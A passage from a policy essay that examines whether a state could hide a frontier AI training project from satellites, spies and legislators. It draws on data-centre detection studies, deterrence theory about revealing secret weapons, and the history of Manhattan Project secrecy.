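| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres | Low, even if nobody disguises it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Between 335 and 1,325 data centres, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines | Good if nobody disguises it, uncertain otherwise |
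| 100,000 | 150 MW | Many of the large AI data centres that companies already run | High if nobody disguises it; hard to hide, but not impossible |

The counts of data centres come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, and companies have built many more since. Even then, Pilz and Heim thought their count of sites above 10 MW was probably too low, because it left out some corporate and Chinese sites. They gave no count at 1 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten could only say that the number fell between the counts for larger and smaller sites.

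Koopmanschap and Barten call it difficult to deliberately conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they do not think a searcher could ever fully rule out a hidden site of that size or one with 10,000. They also say that researchers have barely studied active concealment, so nobody knows how much a determined state could hide.

A government could also split the cluster among a hundred sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each, which would look no more unusual from above than supermarkets. But the updates that chips exchange during training would have to travel between the sites, over links that a foreign intelligence service might notice even if it could not read the messages. Each site would also need its own guards and technicians.

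Concealment will probably get easier. Berg and Ho assume that AI hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the power needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 150 MW to about 10 MW in eight years, close to the level at which satellites start to miss facilities. Better training methods would also reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability.

Epoch's own map gives a rough measure of how much outsiders can find at present. It began with 13 of the largest American sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that by November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, though the true share could plausibly be from 30% to 79%. The best-known public map therefore probably misses more than half of the world's AI computing, and most of the owners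 of that missing capacity presumably have not tried to hide it.

The map has gaps because Epoch usually learns of a site from the news, a company or a permit before it looks for the building. Epoch tends to miss obscure sites below 100 MW. A classified project would make no announcements and could probably keep its permits out of public databases. Some large buildings are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, though one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch once estimated an implausible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because its analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another.

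A national intelligence service has better cameras than Epoch and can steal documents and pay informants, so it would surely find more. But it would also have to search for sites that their owners were trying to hide, which Epoch mostly doesn't have to do.

### Under the sea or in a factory

Teague and colleagues consider whether a state could hide the training of a frontier model in a data center on the seabed. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company now runs commercial ones off Hainan.

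Undersea cables could supply the power, since they already carry far more than 150 MW, and seawater would provide the cooling, but maintenance would be difficult. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians on land fix many such faults by unplugging a part or wiping dust off an optical fibre. Underwater, someone would have to raise the capsule first, or the builders would have to install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays.

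A finished underwater site would be hard to find, though. Teague and colleagues calculate how fast the water must move to hide the heat from a cluster that releases 200 MW and is 100 metres across, if the heat mixes through a layer 10 metres deep. Seawater absorbs about 4 million joules per cubic metre for each degree of warming, so a current of 0.17 metres per second would keep the warming below 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents usually run well above that speed. In a calm lake, the surface might warm by 0.7°C to 2.4°C, which a satellite could detect.

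Listening doesn't help much either. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but so do ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations. A listening buoy would probably have to float within 5 to 20 kilometres of the site, usually inside the other country's territorial waters.

The builders would be much more exposed during construction. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the necessary power cables. Satellites can follow these ships and can spot one that has switched off its transponder. Building the capsules takes the same skill as designing and building full-sized submarines, and only 14 to 17 countries have shipyards that can do that. Repairs would bring ships back to the same place repeatedly.

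Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would do better to hide a cluster on land than at sea, either in a mine with its own power supply or in a building that looks like a factory. Lorries can deliver the equipment in ordinary shipments, and technicians can come and go without arousing suspicion. This qualifies what Hendrycks and colleagues say about digging, because a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is far smaller than the underground one they describe. But a land site may be easier to detect once it is running, and Teague and colleagues did not test disguised land sites against the detection methods they applied to the sea.

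### What a hidden cluster could train

Suppose a state does hide 100,000 H100-equivalents. How good a model could it train?

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, the same share that Berg and Ho use. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The total is therefore:

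100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The second number depends on how precisely the chips calculate. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and nearly twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which are less exact. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, and defines its H100-equivalents accordingly. On that basis, the hidden cluster would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 90 days.

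In July 2025, Berg and Ho put the largest training run to date, for xAI's Grok 3, at about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. A hidden site that draws 150 MW could therefore match the biggest publicly known run of mid-2025 in about three months. If the largest runs have kept growing about fourfold a year, a rate that Epoch has used in its projections, they would have reached roughly 3 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. The site would then complete between a tenth and a fifth of a frontier run in 90 days. It could get closer by running for a whole year, but the largest runs would have grown again by the time it finished.

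Berg and Ho estimate that a national project could gather 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about 100 days. (Multiplying their chips by the 8-bit speed, 40% utilization and 100 days gives roughly the same figure, 1.8 × 10²⁹.) That training run would use more than 300 times as much computation as the hidden cluster could do in its 90 days, also with 8-bit numbers, so the hidden cluster would need about eighty years to match it.

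Berg and Ho expect the national project to draw 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could supply this without great difficulty, for instance by redirecting power stations already planned for 2027. But it could not do so unnoticed, and if it also took most of the country's AI chips, the companies' customers would soon notice their chatbots slowing down. Berg and Ho's estimate assumes ample political support and money and a continuing supply of chips, so it describes what is physically possible, and only a year now remains.

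A government would therefore probably have to choose between a cluster it could hide and one that could overtake the companies. But it can avoid part of this choice by letting a company do the large training run in public and then adapting the finished model in secret, which takes much less computing. One treaty proposal covered by Koopmanschap and Barten would forbid using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would pass that limit in about three days, while drawing roughly as much power as a big supermarket. A government could make a classified hacking model this way in a building that would not stand out to satellite analysts.

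### Seeing the building but not the work

Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips inside a data centre or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images still allow broad estimates of capacity. Epoch's experience mostly supports this, since its analysts think their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. They can use these estimates to work out roughly how much computing a site could do, but they usually can't tell whether it is being used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or design aircraft.

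*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, objects to MAIM on the grounds that states threatening to sabotage dangerous projects must be able to recognise them, and can err in two ways. In a false positive, the United States could see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, American spies could count the chips correctly but miss a new model design that makes each chip far more productive, and China could reach superintelligence first.

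The commentary gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips, computing power and data centres are imperfect guides to progress, because better algorithms and more efficient use of data matter too. Progress may come in sudden jumps. An intelligence service cannot closely watch so many laboratories, some of which have several sites. The spying needed to learn more might provoke a crisis, because a spy who can see how far a rival has got can probably steal some of the work too.

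Sudden jumps in capability are a particular problem for anyone relying on satellites. A data centre takes a year or two to build, so a rival has plenty of warning of new computing capacity, but no comparable warning of when the researchers inside will get something new to work.

The main real example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models required, which it attributed partly to better algorithms. AI Frontiers quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, as reporting that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". The Cipher Brief took this as a sign that American intelligence had not warned them.

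This evidence is suggestive but second-hand, and officials who say they were surprised may have ignored a warning or may not want to discuss one. The commentary says only that the release "possibly" shocked the intelligence services. But DeepSeek wanted people to use its models, and if American officials misjudged it, they could more easily misjudge a laboratory that revealed nothing. DeepSeek's example also weakens the comparison between a hidden cluster and a national project, because a team with better methods can do more with 100,000 chips than the number alone suggests.

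Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that merely serve consumers, and they expect spies to supply much of the information that satellites can't. They write that at most companies a spy needs only an unknown flaw in Slack, the office messaging program, or in the iPhone. That may be true of companies, but a classified site would ban personal phones and keep its messages on an isolated network. Its rivals would have to rely on insiders, who are harder to reach.

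Rivals could see a huge, well-guarded compound but would have great trouble finding out what the project was doing there. This combination is dangerous because they might assume the worst. To reassure them, the government would have to let them see more than it had planned.

### Hiding among ordinary data centres

The government could reduce this risk by making the project look commercial. Epoch AI's map includes 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, or about 200 MW each. The hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be smaller than average. It could occupy a hall in a cloud company's business park under the company's name, so the government would not need to hide the building.

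Outsiders often don't know who uses such sites. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from larger companies, and the arrangements for particular sites are often secret for ordinary business reasons. One more unnamed tenant would attract little attention. A project may also become easier to hide as the industry grows. Epoch AI's report on Horinger puts that site at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also finds that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for another year, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would go from about 9% of the record to under 3%.

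But this disguise conflicts with the security measures that are supposed to justify a government project, so the government would have to decide whether hiding the site or keeping spies out of it mattered more. The isolated site that Harris and Harris recommend would be easy to spot, because its fences and guarded entrances would show up clearly in good satellite images. A shared business park provides better cover, but it also has other tenants, delivery drivers and maintenance contractors, any of whom might work for a foreign intelligence service.

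Hiding the project in a commercial data centre could also put other people at risk. If Beijing learned that one American cloud company was hosting a secret weapons project, it would have reason to suspect the others, and an attack meant for the project might hit a data centre that stores hospital records. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to tell the project's data centres from ordinary ones partly to prevent this.

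A project with the 27 million H100-equivalents that Berg and Ho have in mind could not keep its existence secret, because it would fill more than twenty sites the size of Colossus 2. A project with 100,000 H100-equivalents might stay secret. Although a rival would probably photograph the building, the rival could easily mistake it for another cloud company's data centre.

The feasibility of a capability is easier to keep secret, whether the project is large or small. Rivals can use photographs to put a rough upper limit on how much training a site can do, and heavy spending suggests that somebody expects results, but they can't learn from either whether the model can break their codes. The method is even easier to hide, because a new training algorithm doesn't change the cooling equipment visible on the roof. Satellites can't copy model weights either, though their photographs may help spies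 or saboteurs choose which building to target.

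## The case that governments have their own reasons to reveal

A government may want a rival to know that its hidden model can break the rival's codes, which satellite photographs can't reveal. A weapon that nobody has heard of can't frighten rivals, reassure allies, persuade legislators to vote more money or make voters proud. The politicians in charge of a classified project would still have these audiences to think about, even though the project would have no customers or investors.

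### A deterrent that nobody knows about

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The machine fails to deter an attack because the Soviets mention it only after a rogue American general has launched one. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, a study of when states should show their weapons, recounts that the real Soviet Union built its own version, called Perimetr, and for some time did not disclose it. He also quotes President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, as saying "There's no deterrence in a black program," meaning a secret one.

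Kubrick's machine would have worked just as well if the Soviets had announced it, but many modern capabilities work less well once revealed. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these clandestine capabilities. A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it. But if the United States can disable North Korean missiles before launch by hacking them, it may lose that ability as soon as the North Koreans learn which weakness to fix. An AI model's list of software flaws that no one else has found is much more like the hack, because the flaws can be fixed once they are known.

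A government that keeps a capability secret cannot use it to deter anyone. If it announces the capability without proof, the rival may think it is bluffing. If it demonstrates the capability, the rival may find a countermeasure that destroys both the capability and its value as a threat. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, described the Pentagon's approach in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." His statement does not specify which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

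### When it pays to reveal

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that long peacetime competition can give states a reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Two countries may compete for forty years without fighting, and a capability that one of them saves for war then brings it no benefit. Most scholars had thought that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Robert Axelrod, for instance, saw more value in saving a new technology until it could do the most damage in a war.

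Green and Long expect a state's decision to reveal or conceal a capability to depend on how unique the capability is and how well the rival could respond. "Unique" means that the owner has nothing else that would do the same job, not that rivals would struggle to copy it. A navy with three ways of tracking enemy submarines can reveal one and still track them if the rival counters it. The rival's response depends partly on engineering and partly on bureaucracy, because even a cheap countermeasure may never be adopted if a powerful branch of the armed forces resists it. A state should therefore be most willing to reveal a capability when it has a substitute and the rival would be slow to respond.

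Two episodes from the 1980s are at opposite ends of this scale. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear weapons. The programme could have been extremely valuable in a war, but the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the Americans gave no hint of it. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner and lied about how it happened, the Reagan administration revealed its intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to expose the lie. Those intercepts were useful but far from unique. New procedures and encryption would also have been expensive for the Soviet air defence forces, which Green and Long describe as sclerotic but influential.

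Green and Long test the theory at length on the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines, which the US Navy tracked very successfully in the 1960s. These submarines were supposed to survive a surprise attack and strike back, so Soviet leaders might have bargained less confidently if they had known the Americans could find them. But they could also have built quieter submarines, so the United States kept its success secret. A spy ring then told the Soviets, who responded much as the Americans had feared, and the United States needed years to recover even some of its ability to track the submarines.

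In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) summarises how the competition later changed with the technology. Early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to come fairly close to America. Once the missiles could fly further, the submarines stayed near home, protected by Soviet aircraft and warships. Both governments periodically reconsidered what to reveal. By the mid-1980s American officials often said that Moscow expected Western forces to hunt these submarines in a war, publicising the threat without explaining how anyone would find them.

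*Conceal or Reveal?* presents the submarine history as confirming its predictions. The spy ring is good evidence that exposure can do harm, because the Americans did not choose to be exposed and the damage followed. The evidence about how governments decide what to reveal is weaker. A historian who judges whether a capability was replaceable already knows whether the government revealed it, and the best-kept secrets are missing from the record.

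Partly because of such gaps, *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, 2024) uses a mathematical model of two states in a crisis. In the model, a state might reveal a secret weapon as a substitute for direct military pressure, to restrain a rival who is taking risks, or to make up for setbacks in another war. Mahnken is more doubtful about revealing a weapon in a crisis, because it is unlikely to outweigh the politics driving the two sides towards war. He thinks revealing works better in peacetime. A model can show when a rational opponent should back down, but not whether frightened leaders would believe what they had just seen.

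### Rivals can copy as well as counter

A rival that learns of a new capability may build its own version instead of a countermeasure. In *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange with Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the risk that technology will spread. The objection matters for AI because news that a capability works can be enough to make a rival fund it. A public demonstration also reaches countries it isn't meant for. Iran and Russia would also see a model that Washington demonstrated to deter China.

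The United States developed the B-1 bomber openly, partly because planners expected it to make the Soviets spend more on air defence. But the Soviets also built the Tu-160, a bomber that looks rather like the B-1. According to Mahnken, the B-1 influenced its development.

Green and Long's approach can partly accommodate this, because a government can count copying among a rival's possible responses and reveal less when copying would be easy. Holmes suggests that a government can also limit the damage by showing what a weapon can do while keeping the technical data secret. That protects the method but still reveals that the weapon is possible, so the objection remains strong wherever that is most of what a rival needs to know.

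### Showing part of the truth, or a lie

The American programme to build stealth aircraft, which are very hard to see on radar, did what Holmes later advised. The trade press reported on the research in 1975, within a year of the first studies, and in August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". But the Pentagon did not show the public the F-117, its first stealth attack aircraft, until November 1988, seven years after the plane first flew.

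In the meantime, Green and Long report, American counterintelligence apparently fed the Soviets false details about how stealth worked. This claim needs some caution, since it comes largely from a man who helped run the deception. The Soviets knew stealth was real, and Mahnken says that after the F-117 entered service they raised spending on air defence by 8% a year. Yet in 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. The United States had revealed that the technology was possible but kept enough of the method secret to preserve its advantage.

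Governments can reveal capabilities selectively in many ways. Mahnken's list includes parades, speeches, flyovers and "accidental" leaks, such as the drawing of a nuclear torpedo that appeared on Russian television in 2015. A government can also reveal things through its rivals' satellites. China has put realistic copies of American bases in Japan on its missile test ranges, where American satellites can photograph them.

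Governments can also suggest that they have capabilities they lack. In 1955 the Soviet air force staged a flyover to make its small fleet of bombers look much larger. The best-documented American attempt is the Homing Overlay Experiment, in which the Army tested an interceptor designed to destroy an incoming nuclear warhead by hitting it. In four tests in 1983 and 1984, the interceptor missed its target three times and hit it on the fourth.

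In 1993 four unnamed former officials told the New York Times that the Pentagon had rigged a successful missile-defence test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, they alleged that the deception misled Congress and helped to persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars in response. Congress's auditors investigated, and GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that there had been a plan to deceive the Soviets, but not that it had produced the hit. The Army had planned to blow up the target after a near miss so that it would look like a collision. The plan was in place for the first two tests but affected neither result, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. In the fourth test the interceptor did hit the target, although the testers had made the target easier for its infrared sensor to find. The Pentagon did not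 tell Congress about either the plan or the easier target.

Mahnken writes that the plan lasted through the third test, but GAO's version is probably safer to trust because it rests on the test records. He gives several reasons why the Pentagon gave up the plan. After two misses, it was hard to present the interceptor as reliable. If the Soviets had discovered the bluff, they might have doubted American technology in general. The deception was also hard to manage and took staff away from other work.

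So the planned lie never worked, but the Pentagon did manage for years to leave out a detail that had helped the test succeed. A government could do the same with an AI model by publicising a successful test and omitting the hints that its engineers gave the model. The interceptor tests' effect on Moscow is harder to judge. Soviet leaders did take American missile defence seriously, but Reagan's words may have mattered more than the tests. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that they treated Reagan's statement on the subject as a real threat.

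### Allies, voters and the government's own officers

Allies have to judge strength by what they can see. Holmes argues that countries side with likely winners, and he borrows an example from the strategist Edward Luttwak. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while American ships looked feeble, although they were better, because they kept their missiles inside the hull. A model on a server is even less visible, so a government that wanted to reassure an ally would have to arrange a demonstration, perhaps by letting the model search the ally's power grid for flaws and handing over the results.

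Elections also influence when governments reveal capabilities, but less predictably. Brown announced stealth in the middle of the 1980 presidential campaign, partly, according to Mahnken, to deflect criticism of President Carter for cancelling an earlier version of the B-1. The announcement shocked the stealth programme's managers, though the programme would soon need budgets too large to hide easily. Reagan's administration had accused Carter of playing politics with the secret, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. Neither date had much to do with how quickly the Soviets could respond. A government can use Green and Long's tests to judge when revealing would make strategic sense, but a president who is behind in the polls may reveal a capability without applying them.

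Governments without competitive elections also show off their weapons. China hid its new weapons for years to avoid alarming other countries, then began to parade them, including an anti-ship missile in 2015 and a missile with a hypersonic glider in 2019. Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons in a televised speech in 2018. An authoritarian state that built a powerful AI model in secret might therefore announce it if it thought doing so would intimidate its rivals or raise its standing.

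A government may also have to tell more of its own people about a secret capability so that they can learn to use it. France developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy in the 1860s that its army had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun made little difference in the war with Prussia. Modern compartmentalisation causes a similar problem. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players may not know what a secret capability does and have to trust that it will work. One American war-gamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". Commanders who will rely on an AI model need to practise with it, which increases the number of people who could leak what it can do.

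### Three AI capabilities

Green and Long did not write about AI models, so applying their tests to AI models is an extrapolation. The answers could change with the details of a particular model, and they differ a good deal from one capability to another.

**Finding software flaws.** A software company can often patch a flaw within days of learning about it, so a state with only one way into a rival's air defence network should hide it, as the Americans hid CANOPY WING. But if the state's model finds new flaws every week, it can give one up and replace it. It could prove this ability by privately warning a rival government about a serious flaw in the rival's banking system, and would lose the use of only that flaw. However, the rival might then use its own models to search the rest of its software and fix many other flaws. A country with strong AI companies might do this in months, while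 one that depends on thousands of old industrial controllers might take years. The state therefore has more reason to reveal its general ability to the slower country, but it should keep its list of flaws secret from both.

**Automated AI research.** A model that can do the work of AI researchers would probably be the main source of the state's lead, and nothing else the state owned could replace it. A rival could not patch its systems against such a model, but it could start a similar programme or sabotage this one, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to do. The political gain from revealing the model is uncertain, because the news might persuade the rival to negotiate or make it race harder. This looks like the strongest case for secrecy, unless private companies have already announced that the same thing works. If they have, the state could hide little more than how far ahead it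 was.

**Military planning.** Suppose a model can plan an army's supplies better and faster than officers can. The officers could still do the job without it, and the rival would have no single weakness to repair, so both tests seem to favour revealing. But revealing the model may not deter anyone. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games held in early 2023 for players with at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on their strategy. AI models were much weaker in 2023, and reading that a rival uses AI is different from watching that AI win. Still, the result suggests that a government would need a striking demonstration to deter anyone. It would also want to hide the model's plans, since a rival who knew what the model tends to recommend could prepare for it.

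A government may struggle to reveal one of these abilities without the others, because a single model might have all three. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, identifies a similar difficulty with technologies closely tied to the rest of a country's armed forces and economy. A state that proves it is keeping an agreement on such technologies may expose other capabilities. An ally allowed to question a model freely about supply convoys could soon learn how well the model writes attack code. The government would do better to choose the questions itself and show only the answers.

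### What the state can choose

A company that sells a model has little control over who learns what the model can do, but a state can show a single result to a single foreign minister. It can wait to reveal a capability until a treaty negotiation is going badly, or until it has something better in reserve. It can also publish an official account that omits the most useful details, as the American government did in August 1945 with the Smyth Report on the atomic bomb.

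The drawback of this freedom is that people have less reason to believe a state. A company's customers can check its claims by using the product, whereas a foreign government has to decide whether a demonstration was honest. The best evidence would be a result the audience can verify itself, such as a mathematical proof or a real flaw in the audience's own software. But a state can lose some capabilities by proving it has them. If it can read a rival's messages, it can prove this by quoting one, but the rival will then change its codes. Mahnken notes that codebreaking has historically been among the most heavily protected secrets because rivals can counter it so quickly.

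A state can also benefit from capabilities it hasn't revealed. Mahnken points out that a country with a record of hiding weapons and then unveiling them may gain a reputation for having more in secret. The United States displayed its B-2 stealth bomber only twelve days after it unveiled the F-117, and a Soviet planner could reasonably have wondered what other aircraft it was hiding.

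## What the Manhattan Project and British codebreakers kept secret

The Manhattan Project is the main reason to think that a state could build something enormous in secret. It ran from 1942 to 1946 and cost nearly $2 billion. At its peak it employed nearly 130,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans, and took about 0.4% of the country's output. Yet most Americans first heard of it on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Three days later the New York Times quoted the censorship director calling the project the "best-kept single secret of the war", according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*.

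He was right about some audiences. But Soviet spies had reported on plans for a bomb before the US Army took charge of building one, and the Army spent much of the war investigating leaks at home.

### How the Army hid it

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought each person should know everything he needed for his own job and nothing else. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, engineers split up the factories' blueprints so that no one person could learn much from them, and suppliers had to make an item in one place and assemble it in another. Most workers didn't know exactly what their own building produced, and at one uranium plant in Tennessee the managers gave them a plausible but false explanation.

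Secrecy on the Manhattan Project worked partly because most of the jobs had little to do with physics. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that the factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State accounted for about 80% of the spending, while Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4%. A pipefitter at Hanford could do his job well without hearing of plutonium. An AI project would divide similarly, since the electricians who wire a data centre don't need to know what will run there, but the people who train the model do.

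The Army also controlled the towns where these people lived. Guards patrolled the fence around Los Alamos, and from late 1943 censors read the residents' letters. Undercover agents posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers to watch people they suspected.

The US government relied on the press to censor itself. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. The list also included ytterbium and hafnium, presumably so that uranium would not stand out. The system was voluntary and carried no fines. Groves had at first feared that it would do more harm than good, and a curious editor could indeed learn from the list what to investigate. His staff read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines to check for violations. They let papers near Hanford report that the government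 was taking people's land, because complete silence about something the whole district was discussing would have attracted more attention.

Secrecy slowed the work, though nobody knows by how much. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because people who each held half of an idea were not allowed to talk to each other. Groves thought compartmentalisation had made the scientists more efficient by keeping them to their tasks. Neither was neutral, since Szilard had fought the rules throughout and Groves had written them. James Franck, a physicist who accepted that the secrecy had been necessary, still said it had wasted talent and precious time.

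Groves put speed ahead of security when he had to choose. In June 1943 an Army counter-intelligence officer concluded that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, might still have ties to the Communist Party. The next month Groves ordered Oppenheimer cleared anyway, because he thought the project could not do without him.

### What Congress knew

Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, warned President Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending the Manhattan Project before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The first money therefore came from funds Roosevelt could spend at his discretion, and later sums came from the Army engineers' general budget. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next financial year, which was too much to take from other budgets without telling anyone in Congress.

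On 18 February 1944 Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Army Chief of Staff George Marshall briefed House leaders Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. In June Stimson and Bush briefed Senators Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who reconstructed the episode, says one of the senators was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his own staff where he was going. Thomas later wrote that he had never heard of nuclear fission before that meeting.

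The leaders put $800 million into the 1944 military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found nobody who asked about it.

Even this small circle leaked. Rayburn later told a historian that he once saw one of the seven talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn told the reporter privately that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did.

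Some legislators outside the circle did ask questions. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading a committee on waste in the defence programme, began looking into land purchases for the Hanford works near Pasco, Washington. Stimson asked him to leave the site alone, and Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it, according to *Harry Truman*, a page from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

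Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to put off. He liked to turn up at military sites at his own expense to look for waste, and he noticed that the Army would not let him into Oak Ridge. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes a meeting with him on 24 February 1945. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, told Engel that it had been indiscreet to dictate a letter about the project to a stenographer, and said that he himself did not know the nature of the project. Engel replied that it was his duty to find out how the War Department was spending public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

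Two friendlier congressmen suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this because it would probably satisfy Engel for a while without revealing the bomb. Stimson and one of the two congressmen, John Taber, then persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor by promising him a visit. In May, Engel and four colleagues from the appropriations committee spent two days at Oak Ridge and came home convinced that the money had been well spent.

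The memorandum also explains why keeping Congress quiet was getting harder. Workers on the project, which employed 120,000 people, wrote to their representatives about waste and expensive housing, and the Army's trouble in finding enough labour made the sites better known. Patterson reported "growing restlessness and impatience" among members who could learn nothing officially. He had told one subcommittee that the project had already cost $1.2 billion and then refused to answer several of its other questions. The subcommittee did not object, but the country was at war and the bomb was only six months away. The arrangement might not have survived another two or three years of rising costs.

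Secrecy had also hidden how fast the costs were rising. Bush had guessed $400 million in 1942, and the final bill was five times as much. Groves needed only a few officials and, from 1944, a handful of legislators to agree to keep the money coming. This supports the claim that public money can free a project from having to show results. But those legislators had to know, at least in outline, what the money was for.

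### Who knew what by the summer of 1945

The Army's security officers assumed that Germany, Japan and even the Soviet Union would eventually learn that the programme existed, and they concentrated on protecting its techniques and military purpose. The Americans themselves were not certain that an atomic bomb would explode until the first test on 16 July 1945, so before then they had to hide their growing confidence that it was feasible.

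| Audience | Existence | Feasibility | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | Local people knew of secret sites, and many Washington insiders knew of an atomic weapon | Rumours | Almost nothing |
| Germany | Rumours and suspicion | Not known | Nothing from the project |
| Japan | Rumours | Apparently not known | Nothing from the project |
| Soviet Union | Known from the planning stage in 1941 | Good evidence from 1941 onwards | A great deal, including the design of the plutonium bomb |

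From September 1943 the Army investigated more than 1,500 cases of leaks or "loose talk", according to its own history of the Manhattan Project, quoted in Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF*. Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) adds that the project became the template for the Cold War's secret programmes.

Several leaks reached print. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, reportedly one of the largest ever built from scratch. Around the same time, Tennessee newspapers quoted a general as saying that the Oak Ridge works were secretly making a weapon that might end the war. The censors got both stories withdrawn before they spread far.

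Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, ranks a Cleveland Press article of 13 March 1944 first. John Raper wrote it after a holiday in New Mexico. He described a guarded town called Los Alamos with 5,000 or 6,000 residents, where no mechanic was allowed to finish the object he was making, and he named Oppenheimer as the man in charge. He also repeated local reports of tremendous explosions and a story that Oppenheimer was building a ray that would stop the engines of German aircraft.

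Raper never mentioned an atomic bomb, but Wellerstein observes that a spy already thinking about nuclear weapons would have learned where to look, how big the laboratory was and that a theoretical physicist ran it. Groves had the follow-up stories stopped and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he found out that Raper was in his sixties. The military commander at Los Alamos was less surprised. Months before, a local schoolmaster had told him that everybody in Santa Fe knew about some scientific project there but had lost interest when no more news came out.

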